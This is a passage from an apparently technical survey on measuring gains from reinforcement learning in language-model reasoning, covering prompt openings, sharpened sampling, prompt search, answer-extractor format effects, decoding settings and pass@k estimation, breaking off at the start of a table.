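Without an opening, the base model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* scored about as high as Wang and colleagues' base model did after the search. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* put the request inside Qwen's chat template, while Wang and colleagues used plain text. The template probably gave Qwen3-4B much of the help that an opening gives under the plain prompt, so "Alright" could add less. The AIME 2024 scores fit this explanation. Under the "Answer:" prompt, Wang and colleagues measured 2.4% without an opening and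 10.4% with one, while the base model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* scored 12.5% without one.

The training runs differed too. Wang and colleagues' run sampled about 154,000 responses to MATH problems. The other run had sampled about 471,000 responses to a different set of problems by the checkpoint the researchers used. It produced a stronger model, so an opening had to improve the base model more to match it. The gap could be larger than the paper reports, because its RL-trained model was trained with the "Answer:" prompt and tested with the boxed one.

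The choice of opening may also have limited the base model's performance. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* took "Alright" from the RL-trained model's usual first words and didn't search for an alternative. When Wang and colleagues searched for an opening to use with Qwen3-4B, they found "To determine" instead. The 35% is what one plausible opening recovered, and a better one might recover more.

The opening "Alright," also brought Qwen3-14B level with its RL-trained counterpart on AIME, so difficult problems alone don't explain the disagreement. But for Olmo-3-7B, whose developers trained the RL version, the opening recovered only about half of the gain on AIME 2024. A reasonable reading is that an opening can replace most of a short training run on moderately hard problems, and less of a longer run on harder ones. Testing this properly would require an opening found by search, a good prompt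 and a strong RL-trained model in the same experiment.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed the sampling and left the prompt alone. If the base model gives a whole response $y$ probability $p(y)$, they sample in proportion to

$$p(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

which favours responses that were already probable. Lowering the temperature looks similar but sharpens one token at a time, a difference that *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) stresses. For example, suppose that a response begins with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A leads to six equally likely endings and B to only one, so each response through A has probability 0.1 and the response through B has probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 4$, the sharpened distribution gives B

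$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 6\times 0.1^4} \approx 98\%.$$

Sampling each token at a temperature of 1/4 would choose A 84% of the time, because it doesn't account for how widely the later choices spread.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of a response. They accept each rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new versions are under the base model. Using a single final response, they report results on par with reinforcement learning and sometimes better.

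*What RL Brings to Reasoning* got much smaller improvements when it ran the method with $\alpha = 4$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The scores are pass@1 percentages. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.

| Model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Sharpened sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
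| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did no better overall than greedy decoding, which takes far less compute. The share of AIME responses with no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. Probable text isn't always good, because a loop becomes easy to predict once it has started.

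The approximation itself may be at fault. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that the published samplers never converge on the sharpened distribution and instead search for probable text. In its experiments, a more faithful approximation gave modest gains that varied by model, and selecting one of several ordinary responses did as well or better. Among faster versions of power sampling, *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the delay more than tenfold. These versions make the method easier to include in a baseline, but a study that includes it should also try greedy decoding and selecting from several ordinary responses.

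### Letting a program write the prompt

Automatic prompt search uses a second language model to write prompts for the first. In GEPA, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, the second model reads the first model's failed responses, proposes a revised prompt, and keeps improving the versions that score well. The title of their paper claims that such a search "can outperform reinforcement learning".

Wang and colleagues adapted GEPA to write openings, so its results can be compared directly with reinforcement learning on two base models. For Olmo-3-7B, GEPA found "Let's analyze the problem carefully." This raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42.2% to 67.0%, about three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning, but AIME 2024 accuracy fell slightly, from 12.0% to 9.3%. For Qwen3-14B, a 64-token instruction raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, about half of the gain. The two-token openings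 beat both, even though GEPA had an answer key and the search for them didn't. The researchers ran GEPA only once per model, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the openings, so other runs might do better.

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts. This model sees ten questions with another model's responses and marks, then writes a prompt, and its reward is the accuracy that the prompt produces. The model that answers the questions, gpt-oss-20b, doesn't change. RLPE is therefore a form of prompt search, and its results don't compare prompting with reinforcement learning on the answering model.

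Changing only the prompt can raise a score substantially. On PlanBench, which asks for plans to rearrange blocks, gpt-oss-20b solved about 5% of the problems with the benchmark's own prompt. The trained prompt writer raised this to 46.6%, GEPA to 50.8%, and a prompt written by Claude Opus 5 to 58.1%. On two sets of puzzles and reasoning problems, the trained prompt writer did best, with gains of 16.8 and 12.2 points. If someone had trained gpt-oss-20b on PlanBench and measured the gain from the 5% baseline, a better prompt could have produced more than 50 points of that gain.

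These numbers probably overstate what prompt search would do elsewhere. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting and chose benchmarks on which more reasoning helps a lot, so a good prompt may work mainly by making the model think longer. The model had also already learned to follow instructions, so it is easier to steer with a written prompt than a base model.

### Scaffolds for longer tasks

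A base model may need tools to show much ability on tasks such as program repair. For example, it might fix 5 of 100 programs with a single response, and 25 in a scaffold that runs the tests and returns the error messages. If it fixes 40 after reinforcement learning in that scaffold, the gain is 35 repairs over the single response and 15 over the base model with the same tools.

There is much less evidence for agent tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions, than for mathematics. None of the experiments above tuned a scaffold for a base model, so we can't estimate from them how much of a gain on agent tasks would remain after such tuning. Using one scaffold for both models has the same weakness as using one prompt. The RL-trained model has practised the scaffold's commands, whereas the base model may fail only because it writes a command in the wrong format. A fair test would let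 the base model use simpler commands or see examples of correct ones, and would tune details such as the number of retries separately for each model.

A scaffold can also supply some of the ability. If it divides the repair into steps, selects the right file and rejects bad edits, the model may complete repairs that it couldn't complete alone. If the scaffold runs the same tests that decide the final mark, ten retries amount to ten marked attempts, so both models should get the same number of retries.

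### Rules for a fair search

When a researcher tries many prompts on the test problems and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 100 problems. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 59% on average. Researchers should therefore measure the final score on problems they didn't use to choose the prompt.

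A search for a better opening should be run on both the base model and the RL-trained model. With the boxed prompt, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score from 54.9% to 75.4%, a reported gain of 20.5 points. The gain shrinks to 3.9 points if only the base model is given the opening "To determine". If both models are given it, the gain is 6.4 points, because the RL-trained model also improves, to 77.9%. This comparison is still not quite even, since the search that found the opening used only the base model.

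A score should be reported with the amount of search used to reach it. The table compares four procedures by the number of responses that the model being improved generated. Most of these figures come from multiplying the published settings together.

| Procedure | Responses | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token opening, Wang and colleagues | 9,600 | None |
| GEPA, as run by Wang and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | 300 problems with answers and an outside model |
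| RLPE, for one benchmark | About 128,000, at one per question | Problems with answers and a writer to train |
| Reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues | About 154,000 | 7,500 problems with answers |

By this measure, finding an opening took about a sixteenth as much computation as the training run it nearly matched. The computation needed for each response also matters. An opening adds two tokens to the prompt, although it may lengthen the response, while the version of sharpened sampling in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* takes 160 rewriting steps per response.

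The baseline must exclude prompts that contain the solution, including those that teach a general method. A strong prompt writer may well supply such a method. Claude Opus 5, for instance, could put a complete procedure for stacking blocks into its PlanBench prompt, and the score would then partly measure Claude's knowledge. Reading the winning prompt is usually enough to catch this. Limiting the prompt's length also helps, since a two-token opening has almost no room for a method.

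Finally, the researchers should set a stopping rule before they see any results. Otherwise, they may stop early while the base model still looks weak, or keep going until the gain from training disappears. The simplest rule is to test a fixed number of candidates. Another is to stop when a new round adds less than, say, one point on the selection problems. Returns seem to fall quickly. Expanding the search for Olmo from 20 openings to 500 could add at most 1.1 points, and when Singhal and colleagues had models revise their own prompts, a second round rarely added more than 3 points. If the search finds no improvement, as with Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers should list what they tried so that others can continue the search.

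## Reading the answers out of both models' text

Once both models have written their responses, a program has to find the final answer in each one. This answer extractor is usually a few text-matching rules. If reinforcement learning changes where a model writes its answers, its score can rise because the rules find more of them, even though the answers are no better.

### How an extractor works

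A short program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, is fairly typical:

1. Take the contents of the last box in the response. (A box is a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer.)
2. If there is no box, take the text after "final answer" and a colon or equals sign.
3. Failing that, take the text after "answer" and a colon or equals sign.
4. If nothing matches, the response scores 0. Otherwise, compare the result with the reference answer, character by character.

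These rules can miss correct answers. "So the answer is 42" has no colon, so no rule finds it. The program extracts "42 dollars" from "Answer: 42 dollars", and that doesn't match "42". A rule that takes the last number would handle both, but would pick 18 from "It takes 42 minutes, which leaves 18 to spare".

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends asking for a boxed answer during training and giving no credit to a response without one. This rule works well as a reward, but scoring a base model with it can make the model look worse than it is, because the model hasn't practised the format.

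### The same answer with two different marks

In Lyu's example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-trained successor ended with "Anna's average speed is" and a boxed B. Both answers are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks Qwen2.5-7B wrong.

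Lyu turns the comparison of two extractors into a measure. Let $h$ be the extractor behind the reported gain, $\omega$ a fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in the text, and $A$ the accuracy that each extractor gives a model. The two gains are

$$g_{\text{rep}} = A(\text{RL},h) - A(\text{base},h), \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = A(\text{RL},\omega) - A(\text{base},\omega).$$

The format gain is $D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}$, and the format share is $D/g_{\text{rep}}$. On the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one, so the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

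Rearranging the terms shows where the format gain comes from:

$$D = [A(\text{base},\omega) - A(\text{base},h)] - [A(\text{RL},\omega) - A(\text{RL},h)].$$

The first bracket is the credit the base model loses under $h$, which is part of the baseline shortfall. The second is the credit the RL-trained model loses under $h$. A strict extractor that misses the same number of correct answers from both models lowers both scores but does not change the gain.

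Even with a fixed extractor, the measured gain depends on which extractor is chosen. Lyu ran four extractors, all copied from public code, on the same ARC-Challenge outputs, and the results ranged from a small loss to a gain of 30.6 points.

| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The last box, then phrases and letters in the text | 1.0 |
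| Lyu's fixed extractor | A stated answer, in a box or in the text | 9.8 |
| MATH evaluation code | The last box only | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box; without one, it returns the whole response | 30.6 |

The figure of 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the RL-trained model's. Most of the 56 gave the chosen option on a line of its own, which the fixed extractor's rules don't cover. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter in 43 of the 56. Language models that read both models' full responses to 80 of the questions scored each model at 90.0%. If the gain in correct answers is about 1 point, format accounts for nearly all of the 30.6 points.

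### How much of the gain is format

Lyu applied the method to four pairs of models that other researchers had released. Each pair consisted of a base model of about 7 billion parameters and a successor trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. These tests lie outside the training subject, so a gain on them looks like evidence that learning mathematics improved the model more generally.

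Each model answered up to 500 questions per test under two prompts, one of which asked for the answer in a box. Lyu kept only comparisons in which scoring with the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor found answers at similar rates for both models. That left 46 combinations of pair, test, prompt and extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractor and 4.0 with the fixed one. Pooled over the 46 comparisons, the format share was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

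The RL-trained models boxed their answers more often than the base models, which mostly stated them in the text. Of the responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58% of the RL-trained models' contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models'. Asking for a box narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. The format share was 79% with the prompt that asked for a box and 86% with the prompt that didn't.

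To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had language models read 2,720 of the responses without telling them the correct answer or which model had written the response. Where the extractor found a letter, they agreed with it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where it had found none, and these answers were correct more often for the RL-trained models. Using their readings lowers the format share to 77%.

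The highest and lowest gains measured with public extractors on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points. This median covers all 112 combinations of pair, test and prompt, including those left out of the 82%.

The 82% mostly reflects the use of box-only extractors on Qwen models. The three Qwen pairs, two of which share a base model, account for 98.5% of the pooled gain. The two box-only extractors account for 89% of it, and Lyu, not the extractors' developers, chose to use them on these tests. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, the figure was 56% instead of 82%.

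### Where format explains little

The format share was only 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%) for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with the DAPO method. This base model put 99% of its answers in a box when prompted to, compared with 42% for the smaller base models, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve its formatting. With that prompt, the measured gain was 6.4 points using the public extractors and 5.8 using the fixed extractor.

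However, most of this pair's reported gain came from the other prompt, where the agreement between extractors is less reassuring. The MATH code found a box in at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the RL-trained model's. It still gave gains of 10 to 12 points, close to those from the fixed extractor, which read most of the responses. The gains were similar even though the extractors relied on different sets of answers, so the format share can be low even when an extractor barely works. With only one pair, we also can't tell whether the low share comes from the model's size, the training method or the base model.

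Format also explained almost none of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K, which test the kind of mathematics the models had trained on. The base and RL-trained models each boxed about 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor could find, and format accounted for 1.3% of the gain measured with box-only extractors. Extractors that took the last number in a response gave smaller gains than the fixed extractor, so a poor extractor can understate a gain as well as overstate it.

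The format share also depends on the prompt, sometimes heavily. For one Qwen pair on MMLU, it was 88% and 86% under the study's two prompts but 31% in a pilot with a third prompt. In the pilot, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses. Where it did find an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. So most of the gain in the pilot came from stating an answer at all, which the format share doesn't include.

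Lyu doesn't determine how much of any published gain came from format, including the 18.6-point gain in MMLU accuracy that Zeng and colleagues reported from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zeng and colleagues used their own prompt and decoding settings. On Lyu's outputs for the same pair of models, with the prompt that asked for a box, accuracy changed by +31.8 points with the box-only extractor, +3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Format could still have contributed to many published gains. Lyu surveyed 18 model releases and found 17 sets of results on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject, at least 13 of which relied on answers taken from generated text.

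### Mathematics with an unfamiliar format

In-subject gains may still depend on how answers are extracted, despite the low share on mathematics. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained models on GSM8K and asked for the final answer after four hash signs instead of in a box. Their strict extractor accepted only a number after the hashes, while their lenient one took the last number in the response if there were no hashes. The table gives GSM8K results in per cent and points. All the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so these are not gains over a raw base model.

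| Starting model and prompt | Strict score, before → after | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1 → 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded | 54.4 → 74.5 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one worked example | 55.5 → 72.3 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 78% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2 → 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7 → 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 | Over 100% |

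Rewording the prompt raised the smaller Qwen model's strict baseline by 43 points. Its final strict scores were similar under all three prompts, so most of the difference between the three strict gains comes from the baselines. The lenient gain stayed near 4 points under every prompt. Someone with only the strict scores could have removed much of the format gain by finding a better prompt, but the second extractor removed more of it and required no new model outputs.

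Chang and colleagues also changed the training to see what produced the strict gain. When the reward accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response, the smaller Qwen model's strict gain fell from about 63 points to 7. When both the request and the reward used boxes instead of hashes, its gain was also about 7 points, because the model could already box its answers. SmolLM2 started out poor at both formats and gained about 30 points with either. The strict gain therefore depends on whether the starting model already writes answers in the format that the extractor reads, and probably less on whether the test is inside or outside the training subject.

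People checked some of these results by reading 625 responses from three of the experiments. For the smaller Qwen model, they estimated a gain in correct answers of 2 to 5 points, close to the lenient gain. The sample was too small to rule out no change or a loss, but it clearly ruled out a gain near 64 points.

### Format first, better answers later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed both kinds of score during training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a response earned a reward only if its correct answer was in a box or between answer tags. They measured three things:

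- strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in one of those wrappers;
- lenient accuracy, which also accepts a correct answer elsewhere in the response;
- the wrapper rate, the share of responses that contain a wrapper, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Strict accuracy was roughly the lenient accuracy multiplied by the wrapper rate. The table gives all three as percentages. The starting model appears twice because the paper reports slightly different scores for it in the two experiments.

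| Stage | Strict | Lenient | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the short run | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After the short run | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before the long run | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

In the shorter training run, strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. The longer run raised lenient accuracy by nearly 11 points, so the model got better at finding answers. By then it wrapped almost every answer, so any further gain in strict accuracy would have had to come from more correct answers. Studies that stop after a few hundred steps may therefore measure mostly changes in format.

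The format learned during the short training run also carried over to harder problems. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH-500 by the strict score but only 3 by the lenient one. Judged by the strict score alone, the gain would look like a skill transferring from grade-school problems to competition mathematics.

Du and colleagues also identified patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, most of which were related to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Adding these patterns to the starting model raised its wrapper rate to 60% and its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above that of the model trained in the short run. Lenient accuracy rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. The modified model can't serve as a baseline because finding the patterns required the RL-trained model, but the result supports the view that the short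 run mostly taught layout.

Better formatting doesn't explain all of their results. In a separate evaluation, worked examples raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the RL-trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the base model scored 45.2% with examples, while the RL-trained model scored 61.4% without them.

### When the format is worth having

A format gain is a real improvement for anyone whose software needs the format. For example, a homework-marking program that reads only boxed answers can't use a correct answer given in the last sentence. On the ARC-Challenge questions, the share of correct answers that program could read would be 30.6 points higher with the RL-trained model. This supports the claim that the model is more useful as shipped, but not that it has become better at science. It is also worth checking whether a clearer prompt gives the same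 benefit.

Reinforcement learning may teach one format at the expense of others. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put an answer after the hash signs in 95% of its responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues trained it five times with a reward for boxed answers. The rate then fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the runs, because the model kept boxing its answers, and rose slightly in the fifth. The score for boxed answers wouldn't reveal this drop, so developers should test the formats their users will request.

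A model can also follow the format and put the wrong answer in it. After training with hash signs, the same model sometimes gave two answers to a MATH-500 problem, one in a box and one after the hashes. In 67 of 500 responses, the boxed answer was right and the one after the hashes was wrong. In one response, the model worked out −50 but wrote 50 after the hashes.

### Checking the extractor

Lyu recommends three checks, none of which requires repeating the reinforcement learning.

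The first is to name the extractor behind every score, including its version and any extra steps, because small differences in how people run the same code can change the score. The code released with Qwen2.5-Math has a function that extracts an answer, followed by a separate step that looks for a letter if the function didn't return one. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, the reported gain was 1.0 point with this step and 12.8 points without it.

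The second is to report the base model's extraction rate, the share of its responses in which the extractor finds an answer. Researchers can measure this before training. For Qwen2.5-7B on the three multiple-choice tests, the rate was 31% with the MATH code and 92% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. At 31%, the baseline is a poor measure of how many questions the model can answer. But a high rate doesn't prove that the extractor is good, because an extractor that guesses always returns something. When the Open-Reasoner-Zero code finds no box, it returns the entire response, and Lyu's scoring then takes the first character as the answer. A response that starts with the word "Answer" is therefore scored as option A.

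The third is to save both models' outputs and score them again with a second extractor that accepts answers in the text. This can be done on an ordinary computer without generating new responses. The second extractor should find answers about equally often for both models, or it will create a new bias. In one of Lyu's tests, a looser extractor found answers in 80% of the base model's responses and nearly 100% of the RL-trained model's. The measured gain was 14.2 points with that extractor, compared with 3.8 with the fixed extractor.

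The fixed extractor failed in the same way on a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B. After reinforcement learning, measured accuracy was 19 points lower with this extractor, unchanged with the box-only extractor, and 5 points higher with the Open-Reasoner-Zero code. The fixed extractor found answers in 80 of the base model's 100 responses but only 53 of the RL-trained model's. Among responses where it found an answer, the RL-trained model was slightly more accurate. When extractors give such different results, someone has to read the responses on which they differ, without knowing which model wrote them.

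## Matching decoding settings and number of attempts

Even with a good prompt and extractor, a score depends on how the evaluation program picks each token, where it cuts off each response and how many responses it collects. As with prompts, identical settings can favour the RL-trained model.

### Four settings that can lower a baseline

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$. The sampler turns these scores into probabilities:

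$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperature $T=1$, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values of $T$ give more weight to the most likely tokens. Top-p then removes the least likely tokens, keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 removes only the last.

One bad token can ruin a solution, and longer solutions have more chances to include one. Suppose that at $T=1$ a base model has a 0.1% chance of sampling a ruinous token at each step. Only 37% of its 1,000-token responses would contain no such token. If reinforcement learning cuts the chance to 0.01%, that share rises to 90%. A lower temperature would then help the base model much more than the RL-trained one. Training often uses a high temperature. For example, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng,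 Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled training responses at $T=1$ with no top-p cutoff. Testing both models at $T=1$ therefore favours the one trained with RL at that temperature.

A tight token limit usually lowers the score of whichever model writes longer responses or fails to stop. In Yang's comparison, the base models' scores nearly doubled when the limit rose from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. But reinforcement learning can lengthen responses, in which case a tight limit may lower the RL-trained model's score more.

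The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a new seed gives a new set of responses. It doesn't favour either model on average, but a single unlucky run can produce a low baseline. Base models sometimes vary more between runs than their RL-trained versions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found this with Qwen2.5-7B on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The base model averaged 30.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, while an RL-trained version averaged 58.0% with a standard deviation of 1.6. A base-model run one standard deviation below average would add nine points to the measured gain. Other pairs in the study showed no such difference in variation.

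### How far scores move on small tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied these settings for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. All nine had already been trained on reasoning traces or with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which temperature suits a base model.

| What changed | Values tried | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 runs | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
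| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer | Five clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | Two packages | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Higher temperatures tended to raise accuracy for these models but made it less stable. The choice of computing cluster may affect scores less than it appears to, because if each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone. It is still easy to run the base model and the RL-trained model on the same machine with the same software.

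Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests. They also recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. As with prompts, the settings for both models should come from the same list and be chosen using problems that are not in the test.

### Published gains, measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models on the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so its gains are measured from a much later stage of training than those of the other models.

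| Starting model | RL-trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 64.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
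| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 3.3 → 12.0 |

Most RL-trained successors of R1-Distill-1.5B showed no meaningful improvement. The main exception was DeepScaleR, whose average AIME 2024 score over ten runs was 8.3 points higher than its starting model's. Scores had a standard deviation across runs of 6.6 points for DeepScaleR and 4.8 for the starting model. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives standard errors of about 2.1 and 1.5 points for the averages, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain the gain. A different set of 30 problems might still have suited one model better, and more runs can't remove that uncertainty.

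Gains from the 7-billion-parameter base models held up well on MATH-500, but Oat-Zero's gain didn't carry over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. Contamination could also contribute, since tests with partial prompts suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised some AIME 2024 problems.

Oat-Zero, the RL-trained 7B model from Liu and colleagues, shows how much a single run can matter. In their single run, it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 23 points above its base model. In the ten-run evaluation, it averaged 28.0%, about 7 points above the base model, whose score barely changed. The two evaluations may also have used different prompts.

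A common protocol doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while the instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. The RL-trained version scored only 12.0%, perhaps because the prompt didn't suit it or the base model. Zeng and colleagues, who trained it, had used a simpler prompt for their smallest Qwen models.

Tu and colleagues made similar measurements with 32 responses per problem, using one answer checker and one family of prompts. The three models below all started from R1-Distill-1.5B. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

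| Model | Originally reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The two re-measurements are much closer to each other than to the originally reported scores. But re-measured scores aren't always lower. One Nemotron model scored 6.4 points higher than reported on AMC 2023 and 8.7 points lower on Minerva, another mathematics test.

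Tu and colleagues argue from their comparison that many gains shrink under matched conditions. But they re-measured only the trained models, not the base models. Their table therefore shows that scores are sensitive to the evaluation, but it can't show that the original baselines were weak. A lower score for the RL-trained model doesn't imply a smaller gain if the base model's score would have fallen too.

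Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up measures with similar names. With 32 responses per problem, avg@32 is the average share of correct responses, which estimates pass@1. Maj@32 is the share of problems where the most common answer is correct, and pass@32 is the share where at least one response is correct. Pass@32 can be far higher than the other two.

### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for one problem, an evaluator samples $n$ responses, where $n \ge k$, and counts the number $c$ that are correct. The standard estimate is

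$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With 3 correct responses in 64, pass@1 is $3/64$, or 4.7%. For pass@16, the fraction simplifies to

$$\frac{\binom{61}{16}}{\binom{64}{16}} = \frac{48\times47\times46}{64\times63\times62} \approx 0.415,$$

so the estimate is 58.5%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

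Putting the observed rate of 4.7% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives only 53.6%. On average, this shortcut underestimates the true value, while the formula with groups gives the right one.

Three successes still give only a rough estimate of the success rate on one problem. A 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 12.9%, which corresponds to a pass@16 between 23% and 89%. Averaging over hundreds of problems reduces this uncertainty, but much of it remains with only 30.

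### When the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues made large-$k$ baselines standard in April 2025, when they reported that base models overtake RL-trained ones given enough attempts per problem ($k$). They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

Which model scores higher can depend on the number of attempts allowed per problem. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

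The number of attempts the base model needs to catch up with the RL-trained model also depends on the decoding settings. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its RL-trained SimpleRL-Zoo version on MATH-500 under 24 decoding settings, using the same settings for both models in each comparison. With up to four attempts, the base model scored lower under all 24 settings. It matched or beat the RL-trained model under 2 settings with eight attempts and under 13 settings with 16 attempts.

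Sun and colleagues also fitted a rule for how many base-model responses match a given number from the RL-trained model:

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}.$$

On MATH-500, with $\alpha = 2.64$ and $\beta = 0.6$, one response from the RL-trained model is equivalent to between two and three from the base model, while 16 are equivalent to about 14. The rule also chooses the base model's decoding settings, so this comparison doesn't use identical settings for both models. The rule's predictions were off by about 1 point on MATH-500 for up to 16 attempts, but by 12.5 points on AIME for larger numbers of attempts.

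The AIME comparison itself covers 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
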